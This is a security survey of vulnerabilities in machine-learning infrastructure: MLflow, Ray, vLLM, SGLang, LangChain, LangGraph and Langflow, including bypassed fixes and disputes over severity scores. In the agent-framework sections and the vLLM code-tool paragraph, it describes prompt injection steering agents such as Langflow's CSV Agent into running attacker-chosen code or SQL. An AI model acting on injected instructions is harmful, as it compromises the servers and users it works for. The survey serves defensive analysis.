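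MLflow lets users specify where a registered model's files are stored. It did not properly check these locations, so an outsider could specify another location on the server and download files from it. According to Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023), an attacker could obtain engineers' SSH keys, possibly cloud credentials, and all the models and data on the server or on other servers that accepted the same keys. McInerney overstated how many organizations were exposed when telling the magazine CSO that basically every organization using MLflow risked losing its models and having its Amazon cloud account compromised. An attacker first had to be able to reach the server, though the lack of a login removed the main obstacle for anyone who could.

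MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.2.1, but their release notes did not mention a security fix, so users who read them had no reason to update quickly. Protect AI published the details on March 23, 2023. Four days later, another researcher reported a way to bypass the fix by writing the same file location in a different way. A second bypass followed on April 20. It could expose files on the remote storage where MLflow kept its models, but it did not affect the server's own disk.

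Protect AI reported that version 2.2.3 stopped all of these attacks, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-2780* (2023) lists every version before 2.3.0 as vulnerable to a bypass of the original fix. An operator who relied on Protect AI's version number could have stayed on a vulnerable version.

Path traversal flaws appeared in MLflow again in 2024. Snyk's *Path Traversal Affecting mlflow package* (2024) describes one that resembled an earlier flaw, CVE-2023-6909, and could let an attacker read any file on the server. NVD's *CVE-2024-3848 Detail* describes another that bypassed the fix for CVE-2023-6909.

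A later vulnerability affected MLflow's webhooks, which notify other services of events by sending a request to a web address that a user supplies. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) records that MLflow did not check this address, so someone with an account could use SSRF to reach internal systems.

SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* describes a worse version of the problem that became public later in the year. The default MLflow server let people use the webhook functions without logging in, and one of these functions sent them the internal system's reply. MLflow's developers had added SSRF protection in version 3.10.0, but attackers could get around it. They used the flaw to steal the temporary credentials that cloud metadata services supply to cloud machines. CISA added the flaw to its catalog and urged federal agencies to fix it within two weeks.

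| Flaw | Class | Affected versions | Relation to earlier flaws and fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-1177 | Path traversal | Before 2.2.1 | Original flaw |
| CVE-2023-2780 | Path traversal | Before 2.3.0 | Got around the fix for CVE-2023-1177 |
| CVE-2024-1483 | Path traversal | Before 2.11.3 | Similar to CVE-2023-6909 |
| CVE-2024-3848 | Path traversal | 2.11.0 | Got around the fix for CVE-2023-6909 |
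| CVE-2026-2393 | SSRF | Before 3.9.0 | Original flaw in webhooks |
| CVE-2026-64849 | SSRF | Before 3.15.0 | Got around protection added in 3.10.0 |

Three of these six flaws bypassed an earlier fix or protection. Six flaws are too few to estimate how often MLflow's fixes fail, but the three bypasses probably share a cause. A filter that looks for forbidden text in a file path or URL will miss other ways of writing the same path or URL. It is safer to resolve the path or URL to its destination and then check whether the program may access it. For a URL, the program also has to check the destination when it connects, because the owner of a domain name can change which machine it points to.

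Requiring a login would limit who could exploit a faulty filter, though it would not fix the filter. An operator can also keep the server off the public internet and give it access only to the storage it needs, so that an attacker who steals its credentials can reach less data.

Some platforms both track experiments and run jobs. Kubeflow runs machine learning pipelines on a cluster. A pipeline is a sequence of steps such as preparing data, training a model and testing it. ClearML records experiments and can send jobs to worker machines. An intruder with enough permissions on either platform could start jobs as well as read results, so the operator has to protect it as strictly as a scheduler.

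### Ray and the dispute over missing authentication

The open-source scheduler Ray lets users submit jobs through its web interface and runs them on the cluster. In 2023 Ray had no way to check who had submitted a job. Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found this in August of that year, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8.

Anyscale, the company that makes Ray, said in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of five newly reported problems. The fifth was the missing login, which Anyscale said was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug."

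Anyscale argued that Ray is meant to run any code its users submit. Anyone who can send requests to the Ray dashboard can already use it to run code, so a dashboard bug that allows code execution gives them no new power. Anyscale therefore places Ray's security boundary outside the cluster and makes the operator responsible for keeping untrusted machines from connecting. It also worried that a built-in login would give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect the network.

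Bishop Fox classified the flaw in Ray as missing authentication for a critical function. An attacker could submit and delete jobs, read sensitive information, and potentially take over every machine in the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, the attacker might also obtain the cluster's cloud credentials. Bishop Fox advised users not to expose Ray's services even to a local network.

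NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* marks the flaw as disputed and includes Anyscale's view that the report is irrelevant because Ray's documentation says Ray is only for strictly controlled networks. The CVE Program's current rules leave open whether well-documented insecure defaults count as vulnerabilities, and Ray's missing login is arguably one of those defaults.

Anyscale is right that a login adds little if only trusted people and machines can reach the cluster. But many operators did not restrict access that way, and attackers exploited this. Wiz dates the first of these attacks, later known as ShadowRay, to September 2023, two months before the flaw became public. According to Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022*, attackers compromised AI clusters at numerous organizations and built a self-spreading botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

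The number of exposed Ray servers is uncertain. Positive Technologies reports more than 230,000, whereas Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected machines in March 2024. Different dates and methods may explain part of the gap. Neither figure includes clusters that an intruder could reach only from inside the network, where requiring a login would also have helped.

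Jupyter, like Ray, exists to run its users' code, but its developers turned on a login by default. They explain in the documentation that the login is there because Jupyter can run any code. A login is harder to manage on a Ray cluster, where many machines and automated jobs need the credentials, so it has to be designed carefully, but the difficulty doesn't justify leaving it out.

Anyscale promised in 2023 to add a login as an extra layer of defense, but said nobody should depend on it. Operators have been able to turn on token authentication since Ray 2.52.0. It is optional, so upgrading an old cluster does not by itself keep strangers from submitting jobs.

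### Reaching Ray through a browser

Developers often run Ray on their own computers to test a program before sending it to a cluster. Even if a local copy accepts connections only from the same computer, it may be unsafe without a login because the developer's browser runs on that computer too.

OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes a flaw that let a web page attack Ray through Firefox or Safari. The flaw became public on November 26, 2025, with a severity score of 9.4. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), just visiting a malicious site or seeing a compromised advertisement could let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine.

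The attack uses DNS rebinding. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data, and they tell sites apart partly by name. The owner of a malicious site can change its entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names, so that the site's name points to the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats the local service as part of the malicious site, so the page can exchange data with it.

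Ray's developers had tried to block requests from browsers by checking the User-Agent header, which identifies the browser, but pages in Firefox and Safari could get around the check. A login token would have been a stronger barrier, because a malicious page would not have the token. A service can also refuse requests that use an unfamiliar site name. A company firewall offers little protection, since the request to Ray comes from a browser already behind it.

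This flaw is a problem for Anyscale's position on logins. A developer who followed the advice to keep Ray away from untrusted machines could still be vulnerable, because the request came from the developer's own machine. It could also expose Ray installations on other computers that the browser could reach over the local network.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, but some installations were still vulnerable months later. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on August 17, 2026, almost nine months after disclosure, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray can be hard to find because people often install it as a Python package inside a larger AI project. An administrator who checks only the company's servers and main clusters may therefore miss copies on developers' laptops.

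## Inference servers

An inference server takes requests from untrusted users and passes messages among internal processes that accept each other's messages without checking them. Most serious flaws either let an outsider send those internal messages or come from mishandling input provided by a user or model supplier.

### How a server divides the work

Large models often do not fit on one GPU. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Dividing the weights among 16 GPUs puts about 50 gigabytes on each. A machine commonly holds eight GPUs, so a model of this size usually needs at least two machines that exchange data over a network.

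vLLM splits the job among several kinds of process. An API server receives requests over the web, converts text into numbers, loads any images or video, and returns the model's reply. Behind it, an engine process runs the scheduler, which decides which requests to handle next. The engine also manages the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing text it has already read. Each GPU has a worker process that loads a share of the weights and does the calculations. A typical server with four GPUs runs six processes, and one arrangement of eight GPUs runs 17.

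The API server and the engine communicate through ZeroMQ, a library for sending messages between programs. Other internal traffic, such as copies of the KV cache, can travel between machines.

### Trust boundaries and network interfaces

The API server sits between the public and the rest of the system, so it has to check whatever users send. The engine and workers generally do not check who sent them a message. vLLM's *Security* guide says that all traffic between machines is insecure by default and that operators must put those machines on an isolated network. vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed computing tools, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers left out authorization to make the tools faster.

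A computer usually has several network interfaces, each with its own address. The loopback interface carries traffic only between programs on the same computer, while others may connect it to a company network or the internet. Other machines cannot reach a program that listens only on loopback. If the program listens on every interface, anyone who can reach the computer can connect to it, unless a firewall stops them. Listening on every interface is convenient when worker processes on other machines need to connect, because the developer does not have to find out which address they will use.

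The consequences of an exposed channel depend on what it carries. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* describes a vLLM channel, open on every interface, that let outsiders read the requests passing between machines. The Mooncake flaw in vLLM, which scored 9.8, was worse because the receiving program unpickled whatever arrived. Those connections also listened on every interface, according to OSV.

Operators could set vLLM to limit KV cache transfers to a single address, but PyNcclPipe, one of its transfer methods, ignored the setting and listened on all network interfaces (CVE-2025-47277). An attacker on any connected network could then run commands on the server. According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), three parties reported the flaw independently. It affected only installations of versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 that used vLLM's older engine, V0.

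An operator can make vLLM require an API key, but the key protects only some of the functions on its public web server. Depending on the configuration, a caller without a key may still be able to query the model, pause the server or change the model's weights. vLLM's developers recommend putting vLLM behind another server that forwards only approved types of request. Until version 0.22.0, callers could also bypass the key check on the functions it was supposed to protect, as NVD's *CVE-2026-48746* records.

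### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found a vulnerability in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. Llama Stack received internal messages with a function from pyzmq, the Python version of ZeroMQ. The function unpickles every message automatically, so anyone who could connect to the channel could run code on the server.

The flaw, CVE-2024-50050, was in Llama Stack's default inference software. Installations that used an outside service for inference, such as Amazon Bedrock, were not affected. Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* says that the company reported the problem on September 29, 2024, and that Meta released a fixed version, 0.0.41, on October 10. The new version sends messages as JSON.

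A pyzmq maintainer agreed the function was unsafe with untrusted data but said Meta, not pyzmq, had chosen to use it on an open connection. The maintainers then added a clear warning to the documentation and changed their examples to sign messages. Until then, a developer could easily have assumed the function was an ordinary way to receive data.

Oligo later found the same pattern in five other projects and named it ShadowMQ. The table shows how each had responded by November 2025, according to Oligo Security and The Hacker News.

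| Software | CVE number | Response | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 | Fixed |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine the default | Old engine still vulnerable |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added message authentication in version 0.18.2, spring 2025 | Fixed |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 | Fixed |
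| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | Unpatched |
| SGLang | None | Partial changes | Incompletely fixed |

vLLM's maintainers say they decided not to fix the vLLM flaw, although Oligo describes it as fixed. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, they considered the necessary changes too invasive for an engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw matters only when that engine splits a model across several machines. The secondary machines connect to a primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an intruder who controls the primary can take over the rest. Anyone who still uses the old engine this way has to rely on a secure network.

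NVIDIA's fix uses an HMAC, a code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver rejects a message if the code is wrong. This blocks senders who don't have the key, but anyone who steals it can run code if the program still unpickles messages that pass the check. JSON and msgpack, which hold only data, avoid that problem. MITRE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) records another deserialisation flaw in TensorRT-LLM, which NVIDIA disclosed in May 2026.

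### How the flaw spread

The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, an open-source inference server that competes with vLLM. Its vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM." Oligo also traced the code in Modular Max to both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo gives no comparable evidence for TensorRT-LLM or Sarathi-Serve, or for the idea that the pattern began with Llama Stack. Some of these developers may have independently picked the same convenient function.

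A fix in one project does not protect the others. Developers who copy a file do not automatically receive later corrections, and the original's CVE number does not cover the copy, so the copy's users may not know they are vulnerable. In November 2025, SGLang's users had no CVE number to look up, although its maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis. According to SGLang's GitHub page, its users included xAI, LinkedIn and several large cloud providers.

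Several projects have had a similar flaw in how they handle chat templates. A chat template, often stored in the model file, arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. If a server evaluates the template without restrictions, a malicious model file can run code on the server through template injection. The Hacker News (2026) links such a flaw in SGLang (CVE-2026-5760) to a 2024 flaw in llama_cpp_python, a package for running models locally, and to a less severe problem in the same part of vLLM, fixed in late 2025. The remedy is to evaluate templates in a restricted environment, which the Python template library these projects use already provides.

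In SGLang, the malicious template ran when someone asked the server to rank documents by relevance. CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon center that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, got no response from SGLang's maintainers. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

### SGLang's flaws in 2026

The template flaw was one of 14 in SGLang that CERT/CC described in five notices between March and July 2026. Eight of the 14 involved pickle or dill, a Python format with the same weakness.

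| Notice | Affected functions | Possible consequences | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Multimodal generation, dividing encoder work among machines, and replaying crash records | Code execution | 0.5.10 |
| April 20 | Ranking documents | Code execution through a malicious model | 0.5.11 |
| May 18 | Multimodal generation, including file uploads and custom output processing | Code execution, and writing files outside the intended folder | None at publication |
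| July 16 | Backup system for models split into "experts" | Code execution | None at publication |
| July 30 | Six flaws, in functions such as loading weights and fetching images | Code execution, theft of keys and theft of weights | None at publication |

The two most serious flaws in the March notice closely resembled ShadowMQ. CERT/CC explains that SGLang unpickled messages from anyone who could reach certain network ports. Version 0.5.10 fixed these flaws, but researchers found the same mistake in a scheduler in May and in the backup system in July.

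SGLang's developers tried to make one function safer by blocking a list of dangerous pickle operations. The list was incomplete, and according to CERT/CC's July 30 notice, an attacker could bypass it and run commands without logging in. Pickle scanners that rely on such lists have the same weakness. Another of the July flaws arose because SGLang could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader when updating a model's weights from a Hugging Face repository.

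By then, the developers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack. CERT/CC welcomes the work in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) but notes that pickle was still the default for internal messages. Operators could change that setting. For the other unpatched flaws, CERT/CC could only advise them to restrict network access and turn off functions they did not need.

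One of the July flaws did not require an attacker to run any code. If an operator had not set up API keys, a stranger could make SGLang send the model's weights to another machine. Moving weights between machines is a legitimate function, but SGLang did not check who sent the request. For a lab with an unreleased model, this could be as damaging as a full takeover of the server.

Many of the flaws affect only optional features, which limits how many installations are at risk, though a feature that is off by default may still be widely used. The security firm Antiproof points out that SGLang's documentation recommends turning on custom output processing, the feature affected by one of the May flaws, when serving the popular models DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

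Sources also disagree about whether the vulnerable scheduler from the May notice listens on every network interface by default. CERT/CC says it does. Antiproof says that the code defaults to loopback, but that all the serving examples in the official installation guide tell users to listen on every interface. If Antiproof is right, users who follow the guide still expose the scheduler.

### Flaws in handling users' inputs

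A private network for internal messages does not protect the API server, which has to accept data from outside. Some of the worst flaws in vLLM have been in the code that processes this data.

One vulnerability in vLLM, CVE-2025-62164, involved prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. vLLM let users send these instead of text and opened them with PyTorch's loading function. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* explains that PyTorch 2.8.0 had turned off, by default, a check on sparse arrays, which store mostly-zero data compactly. A malformed array could therefore corrupt the server's memory, crash the server and potentially run code. The flaw affected vLLM from version 0.10.2 until the fix in 0.11.1, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*.

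Even a well-formed sparse array of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM now checks the expanded size before allocating memory. It has similar limits for images and audio.

A second flaw, CVE-2026-22778, combined two bugs. When a user sent an invalid image, vLLM's error message revealed an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable addresses to make memory corruption harder to exploit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) estimates that the leak reduced the guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then run code on the server by exploiting a memory bug in the software that decodes images and video. vLLM version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

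Many inference servers download images and video from whatever link a user supplies. A user can therefore supply a link to an internal system and make the server send a request to it, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). An attacker might obtain cloud credentials this way or interfere with the service itself. OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* gives the example of sending false reports about a vLLM server's workload to the system that decides how many servers to run, which could lead to a shutdown.

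LMDeploy, another open-source inference server, had an SSRF flaw because it did not check whether an image link led to an internal address. OSV's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and lists 0.12.3 as the fixed version. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers were exploiting it within 13 hours of disclosure.

LMDeploy's later versions did check a link's initial address, but if the website redirected to a different address, LMDeploy followed the redirect without checking it (CVE-2026-63764). OX Security's *CVE-2026-63764* reports that the researcher George Chen privately told the developers about the flaw on June 12, 2026, and got no answer. Chen made it public 36 days later, and the developers added a fix to their code within two days. They had not yet released a version with the fix when OX wrote about it, so most users had no ordinary update to install for a publicly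 known flaw.

vLLM's developers made a related mistake. Their check and their download code interpreted some web addresses differently, so a link could pass the check and still lead somewhere forbidden, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026). vLLM now lets operators list the websites from which it may download media and refuse redirects. The list is the stronger protection, but it is impractical for a public service whose users link to images all over the web. Such a service needs a firewall that stops the server from contacting internal systems.

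### The dispute over severity

Severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw that began the ShadowMQ investigation differ widely. News reports often give both 6.3 and 9.3, but these are not directly comparable because the 6.3 uses CVSS version 3.1 and the 9.3, from the security company Snyk, uses version 4.0. According to Oligo, Snyk also scored the flaw 9.8 under version 3.1, which is 3.5 points higher than the 6.3.

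CISA assigned the lower score of 6.3, although Oligo attributes it to Meta. In the official record, reproduced by GCVE (2024), Meta's entry has no score, and CISA added its own a day after publication. CISA's score is lower because it assumed that an attacker would need an ordinary account and that the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability would all be low. The internal channel was not the reason, since CISA rated the attack vector as Network.

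Under the CVSS formulas, those choices give an impact of 3.37 and an exploitability of 2.84. The highest ratings, which produce a 9.8, give 5.87 and 3.89. About 70% of the gap comes from the impact ratings, which are hard to defend because someone who can run code on an inference server can usually read its data and shut it down. A separate assessment in the same CISA entry also rates the technical impact as total.

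CVE-2025-47277 is a vLLM flaw in which a program ignored the setting for its network address. The official score is 9.8, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* scores it 7.5 and rates it Moderate. Red Hat agrees that the potential damage is high, but argues that an attacker would first need access to a poorly isolated network because, according to vLLM's documentation, the internal channel is only for use inside a secured cluster. It therefore rates the attack vector Adjacent Network (0.62) and the attack complexity High (0.44), which reduces the exploitability score from 3.89 to 1.62.

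Red Hat's score makes sense for its own customers because its products isolate vLLM by default. The company rated the flaws in prompt embeddings and media more severely, partly because outsiders could reach them without logging in. For an administrator with limited time, a flaw in the public interface is usually more urgent to fix than one reachable only from a private network.

However, 7.5 is too low as a general score for vLLM. Under FIRST's rules, scorers should assume the configuration that an attack requires, and the flaw affected operators who had tried to restrict the channel and believed they had succeeded. Similarly, CERT/CC notes that the message broker involved in SGLang's March flaws listened on every interface without users' knowledge.

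Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections exposed to the public internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI systems are vulnerable. It does show that operators often fail to keep these connections private, regardless of the guidance in the documentation.

Code running inside a network may be able to reach services that are closed to the internet. vLLM offers an optional demonstration tool that takes Python code written by the model and runs it in a container, an isolated environment for running programs. By default, this container may be able to reach the host's internal network. vLLM's security guide warns that someone could use prompt injection to influence the code and attack PyTorch's unprotected internal services from the container. An operator who turns on the tool therefore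 needs to block the container's access to those services, as well as access from outside the network.

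## Agent frameworks and visual workflow builders

In some agent frameworks, developers build agents by writing code. Others, called visual workflow builders, let users design an agent by connecting boxes in a diagram on a web page. Most of the serious flaws in this software are ordinary web flaws, but an attacker can reach some of them only through the model.

### One step of an agent

Suppose someone asks a company's support agent how many orders were late last month. The framework builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the question, the earlier conversation and any documents it has looked up. The model replies with text that names a tool, such as the orders database, and the query to send. The framework parses this text, calls the tool, and saves the result and the conversation for the next step.

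| Stage | What the framework handles | Flaws that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the prompt | Messages, documents, web pages | Prompt injection, template injection, SSRF |
| Parsing the reply | Text naming a tool and its inputs | Code injection |
| Calling the tool | Code, commands, queries, file names, web addresses | Code, command and SQL injection, path traversal, SSRF |
| Saving state | Conversations and intermediate results | SQL injection, unsafe deserialisation |

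Prompt injection alone changes only what the model writes, and the harm comes when a later stage acts on that text.

A visual builder adds a web server around these steps, with accounts, file uploads and stored keys. An outsider may be able to exploit a missing login or a path traversal flaw in that server without any model running.

### LangChain and LangGraph

LangChain is an open-source framework for building agents and other applications on language models. An early component, LLMMathChain, had the model turn a math question into code and then ran that code in Python. Anyone who controlled the question could therefore influence the code (CVE-2023-29374).

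*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar flaw from 2025 in Langroid, another framework (CVE-2025-46725). Langroid let the model write a calculation to perform on a table of data and then ran it as code, so an attacker could take over the machine with a malicious calculation. Developers keep building such components because writing code is a good way for a model to do calculations. They can make these components safer by accepting only arithmetic or by running the code in an isolated environment.

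A more recent LangChain flaw, CVE-2025-68664, was in the functions that save data. LangChain puts a reserved label on saved entries that it should later rebuild as its own objects. The functions did not check whether a user's data contained the same label. When LangChain reloaded such data, it treated the user's entry as one of its own objects, which could let an attacker extract secrets. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 fixed the flaw.

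MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) gives the vulnerability a severity score of 9.3, partly because the damage could spread beyond LangChain. If the scorer had judged that the damage would stay within LangChain and left the other ratings unchanged, the score would have been 8.2. CISA's assessment in the same record rates the technical impact as only partial.

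LangGraph, from the same developers, is for agents that work through many steps and need to remember their progress. It saves this progress in checkpoints, which here are records of an agent's state, not copies of a model. The Hacker News reports three flaws in the software that stores and loads them, all found by the researcher Yarden Porat:

- CVE-2025-67644 was an SQL injection flaw in the package that keeps checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. It scored 7.3, and version 3.0.1 of the package fixed it.
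- CVE-2026-28277 was an unsafe deserialisation flaw in LangGraph itself. It scored 6.8, and version 1.0.10 fixed it.
- CVE-2026-27022 let an attacker alter searches in the package that keeps checkpoints in Redis, another database, and so get around access controls. It scored 6.5, and version 1.0.1 fixed it.

None of the three scores is in the Critical range, but Porat found that the first two flaws together could let an attacker run code on the server. LangGraph's maintainers said the deserialisation flaw matters only after an earlier break-in, because an attacker would first have to tamper with the stored checkpoints. The SQL injection flaw undermines that assumption because it lets an outsider influence what the database returns. CVSS scores rate each flaw separately, so they do not show that one flaw can satisfy the preconditions of another.

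The combination affected organizations that ran LangGraph on their own servers, used one of the two storage packages and let users supply search filters. LangChain's hosted service was not vulnerable. The fixes are in separate packages, so updating only LangGraph itself leaves the SQL injection flaw in place.

LangGraph stored its checkpoints in msgpack, which Modular and the SGLang developers chose as a safer replacement for pickle. LangGraph's loader could still rebuild program objects from the stored data, so changing the format helps only if the loader also stops rebuilding whatever objects the data describes.

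### Langflow's six flaws

Langflow is an open-source visual builder, and IBM handles its vulnerability reports. Each box in a Langflow diagram is a component written in Python, and users can write their own. A Langflow server therefore has to run its users' code, much as a notebook server does. It also tends to store the keys for every service its workflows use.

Six flaws published between April 2025 and March 2026 cover most of the ways into such a server.

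| Flaw | Class | Fixed version | CISA listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing authentication on code validation | 1.3.0 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Accepting requests from any website | 1.7.0 | May 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Running untrusted code during validation | 1.9.0, according to CISA | July 21, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-27966 | Code execution through prompt injection | 1.8.0 | None confirmed |
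| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection through public workflows | 1.9.0 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | Path traversal in file uploads | 1.9.0 | Not listed a week after reported attacks |

Only CVE-2026-27966 involves a language model. The other five could occur in any web application that runs its users' code and accepts their files.

Attackers have exploited at least five of the six flaws in the table, one of them within days of publication. They have also exploited Langflow flaws outside the table. *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS*, an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency (CSA), covers CVE-2026-9198, a code injection flaw that could be exploited without a login on default installations. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768.

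The fixed versions are less certain than the table suggests. CISA's entry for CVE-2026-0770, reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-0770 (GCVE-0-2026-0770)* (2026), links to Langflow 1.9.0 and gave federal agencies three days to act. Six days after that entry appeared, the security company AhnLab still said in its *Langflow Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-0770)* that no patch existed. It advised keeping Langflow off external networks, which is sensible whether or not 1.9.0 fully fixes the flaw.

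Users also had to wait for some fixes. According to The Stack (2026), the security company Tenable reported the file upload flaw to Langflow's maintainers in January 2026. A CVE record made the flaw public on March 27, 18 days before version 1.9.0 was released on April 14.

### Why code validation failed twice

Langflow checks the code of a custom component before using it. Python runs some parts of a function when it defines the function, before anything calls it. The security company Corgea explains that Langflow's check could therefore run code that a user had submitted only for validation.

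Before version 1.3.0, Langflow's check did not require a login. MITRE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) classifies this first flaw as missing authentication and scores it 9.8. Langflow's developers fixed it by requiring a login, according to MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026). The check could still run code, so the server's safety depended on the login.

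Attackers could get around Langflow's login through a user's browser. Langflow accepted requests from any website and let the browser attach the user's login cookie to them. If a logged-in user visited a malicious page, the page could obtain a fresh login token for their account. MITRE's *CVE-2025-34291* (2025) explains that the attacker could then use Langflow's own code-execution functions. This activity would look like a normal session to the server, and Corgea notes that the requests could come from the victim's own internet address, which makes blocking suspicious addresses ineffective.

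CVE-2026-0770 was the second critical flaw in the validation function. It involved a different part of the data submitted for checking and could give an attacker full control of the machine. According to its record, exploiting it required no login, even though it affected version 1.4.2, which was released after the developers had added a login requirement.

Langflow's automatic login setting probably explains this. When it is on, Langflow logs in every visitor as a superuser without a password, so requiring a login offers little protection. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) found that the setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026, although its description in Langflow's code included a warning that it "should only be used in development environments."

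A third critical flaw, CVE-2026-33017, allowed the same kind of code execution through Langflow's public workflows, which users publish for anyone to run without an account. The function that runs these workflows should have used only the stored version, but it also accepted a replacement from the visitor and ran any code inside it. Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of a public workflow, so the developers needed to make the function ignore the visitor's version.

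Langflow's code validation failed twice because the first fix restricted who could use the check but didn't change what it did. A check that examined the structure of the Python code without running it would have been much less dangerous. That change would not have made Langflow safe by itself, because an attacker who got past the login could still add and run a custom component. Operators who need custom components should therefore isolate the server and give it only the keys its workflows require.

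### Incomplete fixes and lasting damage

IBM's later bulletins describe more protections that covered only some routes. For example, an administrator can forbid custom components, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* explains that a user with an account could get around the ban through PythonFunction. This built-in component lacked the check that restricted other components.

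Langflow's code for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, also contained a mistake. It listed the settings that required a key but left out the default one. When a related optional feature was on, callers without a key could get a superuser's rights. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* describes this as an incomplete fix for an earlier problem.

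Langflow also scans code that its built-in AI assistant writes. According to IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation*, weaknesses in this scanning and related checks could let a user with an account run arbitrary code. Source code scanners have much the same difficulty as pickle scanners.

In late October 2026, IBM disclosed two more critical flaws that attackers could exploit without an account. They affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and the only fix was to upgrade to version 1.13.0. IBM's bulletin attributed one of the four flaws it covered to an incomplete fix of a control on automatic login. Version 1.13.0 turned automatic login off by default, a change equivalent to one Jupyter's developers had made years earlier.

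Corgea counted 29 Langflow CVE records that IBM published on a single day that month, six rated Critical and 11 High. The count could be high because the software is unusually insecure, because researchers are examining it unusually closely, or because IBM documents flaws more thoroughly than other maintainers do. The repeated incomplete fixes are better evidence of a design problem than the number of records.

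Automatic login also makes some of the severity scores misleading. MITRE's *Langflow* (2026) scores the file upload flaw 8.8 because an attacker needs an ordinary account. On a server that logs in every visitor, anyone who can connect meets this requirement. Without it, and with the other ratings unchanged, the score would be 9.8. An administrator who patched Critical flaws first could therefore have delayed fixing this one without good reason.

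CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw that let outsiders read the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw, but someone who had already copied the key could keep making valid tokens after the update, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key as well.

IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* describes a flaw that let outsiders see the passwords and keys saved in any public workflow (CVE-2026-9131). These could include keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases. Version 1.11.0 fixed the flaw, but any stolen keys would have kept working until their owners revoked them.

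### Flaws that need a model

NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* describes the only flaw in the table that depends on a model. Langflow's CSV Agent answers questions about spreadsheet data. Langflow had permanently turned on a LangChain setting, with "dangerous" in its name, that gave the agent a tool for running Python. An attacker could therefore use prompt injection to run commands on the server.

A login offers less protection here because the attacker would not need to connect to Langflow. An employee with a legitimate account might ask the agent about a spreadsheet from a stranger, and text in the spreadsheet could influence what the agent ran.

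Ma and colleagues also describe a flaw (CVE-2024-12911) in LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to data. LlamaIndex had a model write SQL and sent it directly to the database, so a malicious query could create files on the server. The standard defense against SQL injection, separating the query from the values, does not work here because the model writes the whole query.

LlamaIndex's developers instead used the database's built-in permission system to block the dangerous operation while still allowing ordinary reads. This works regardless of who wrote the query or how they phrased it.

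ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chatting with models, had a cross-site scripting flaw like Jupyter's, except that the malicious script came in a model's reply instead of a notebook file (CVE-2024-3402). The developers fixed it by cleaning every message just before displaying it.

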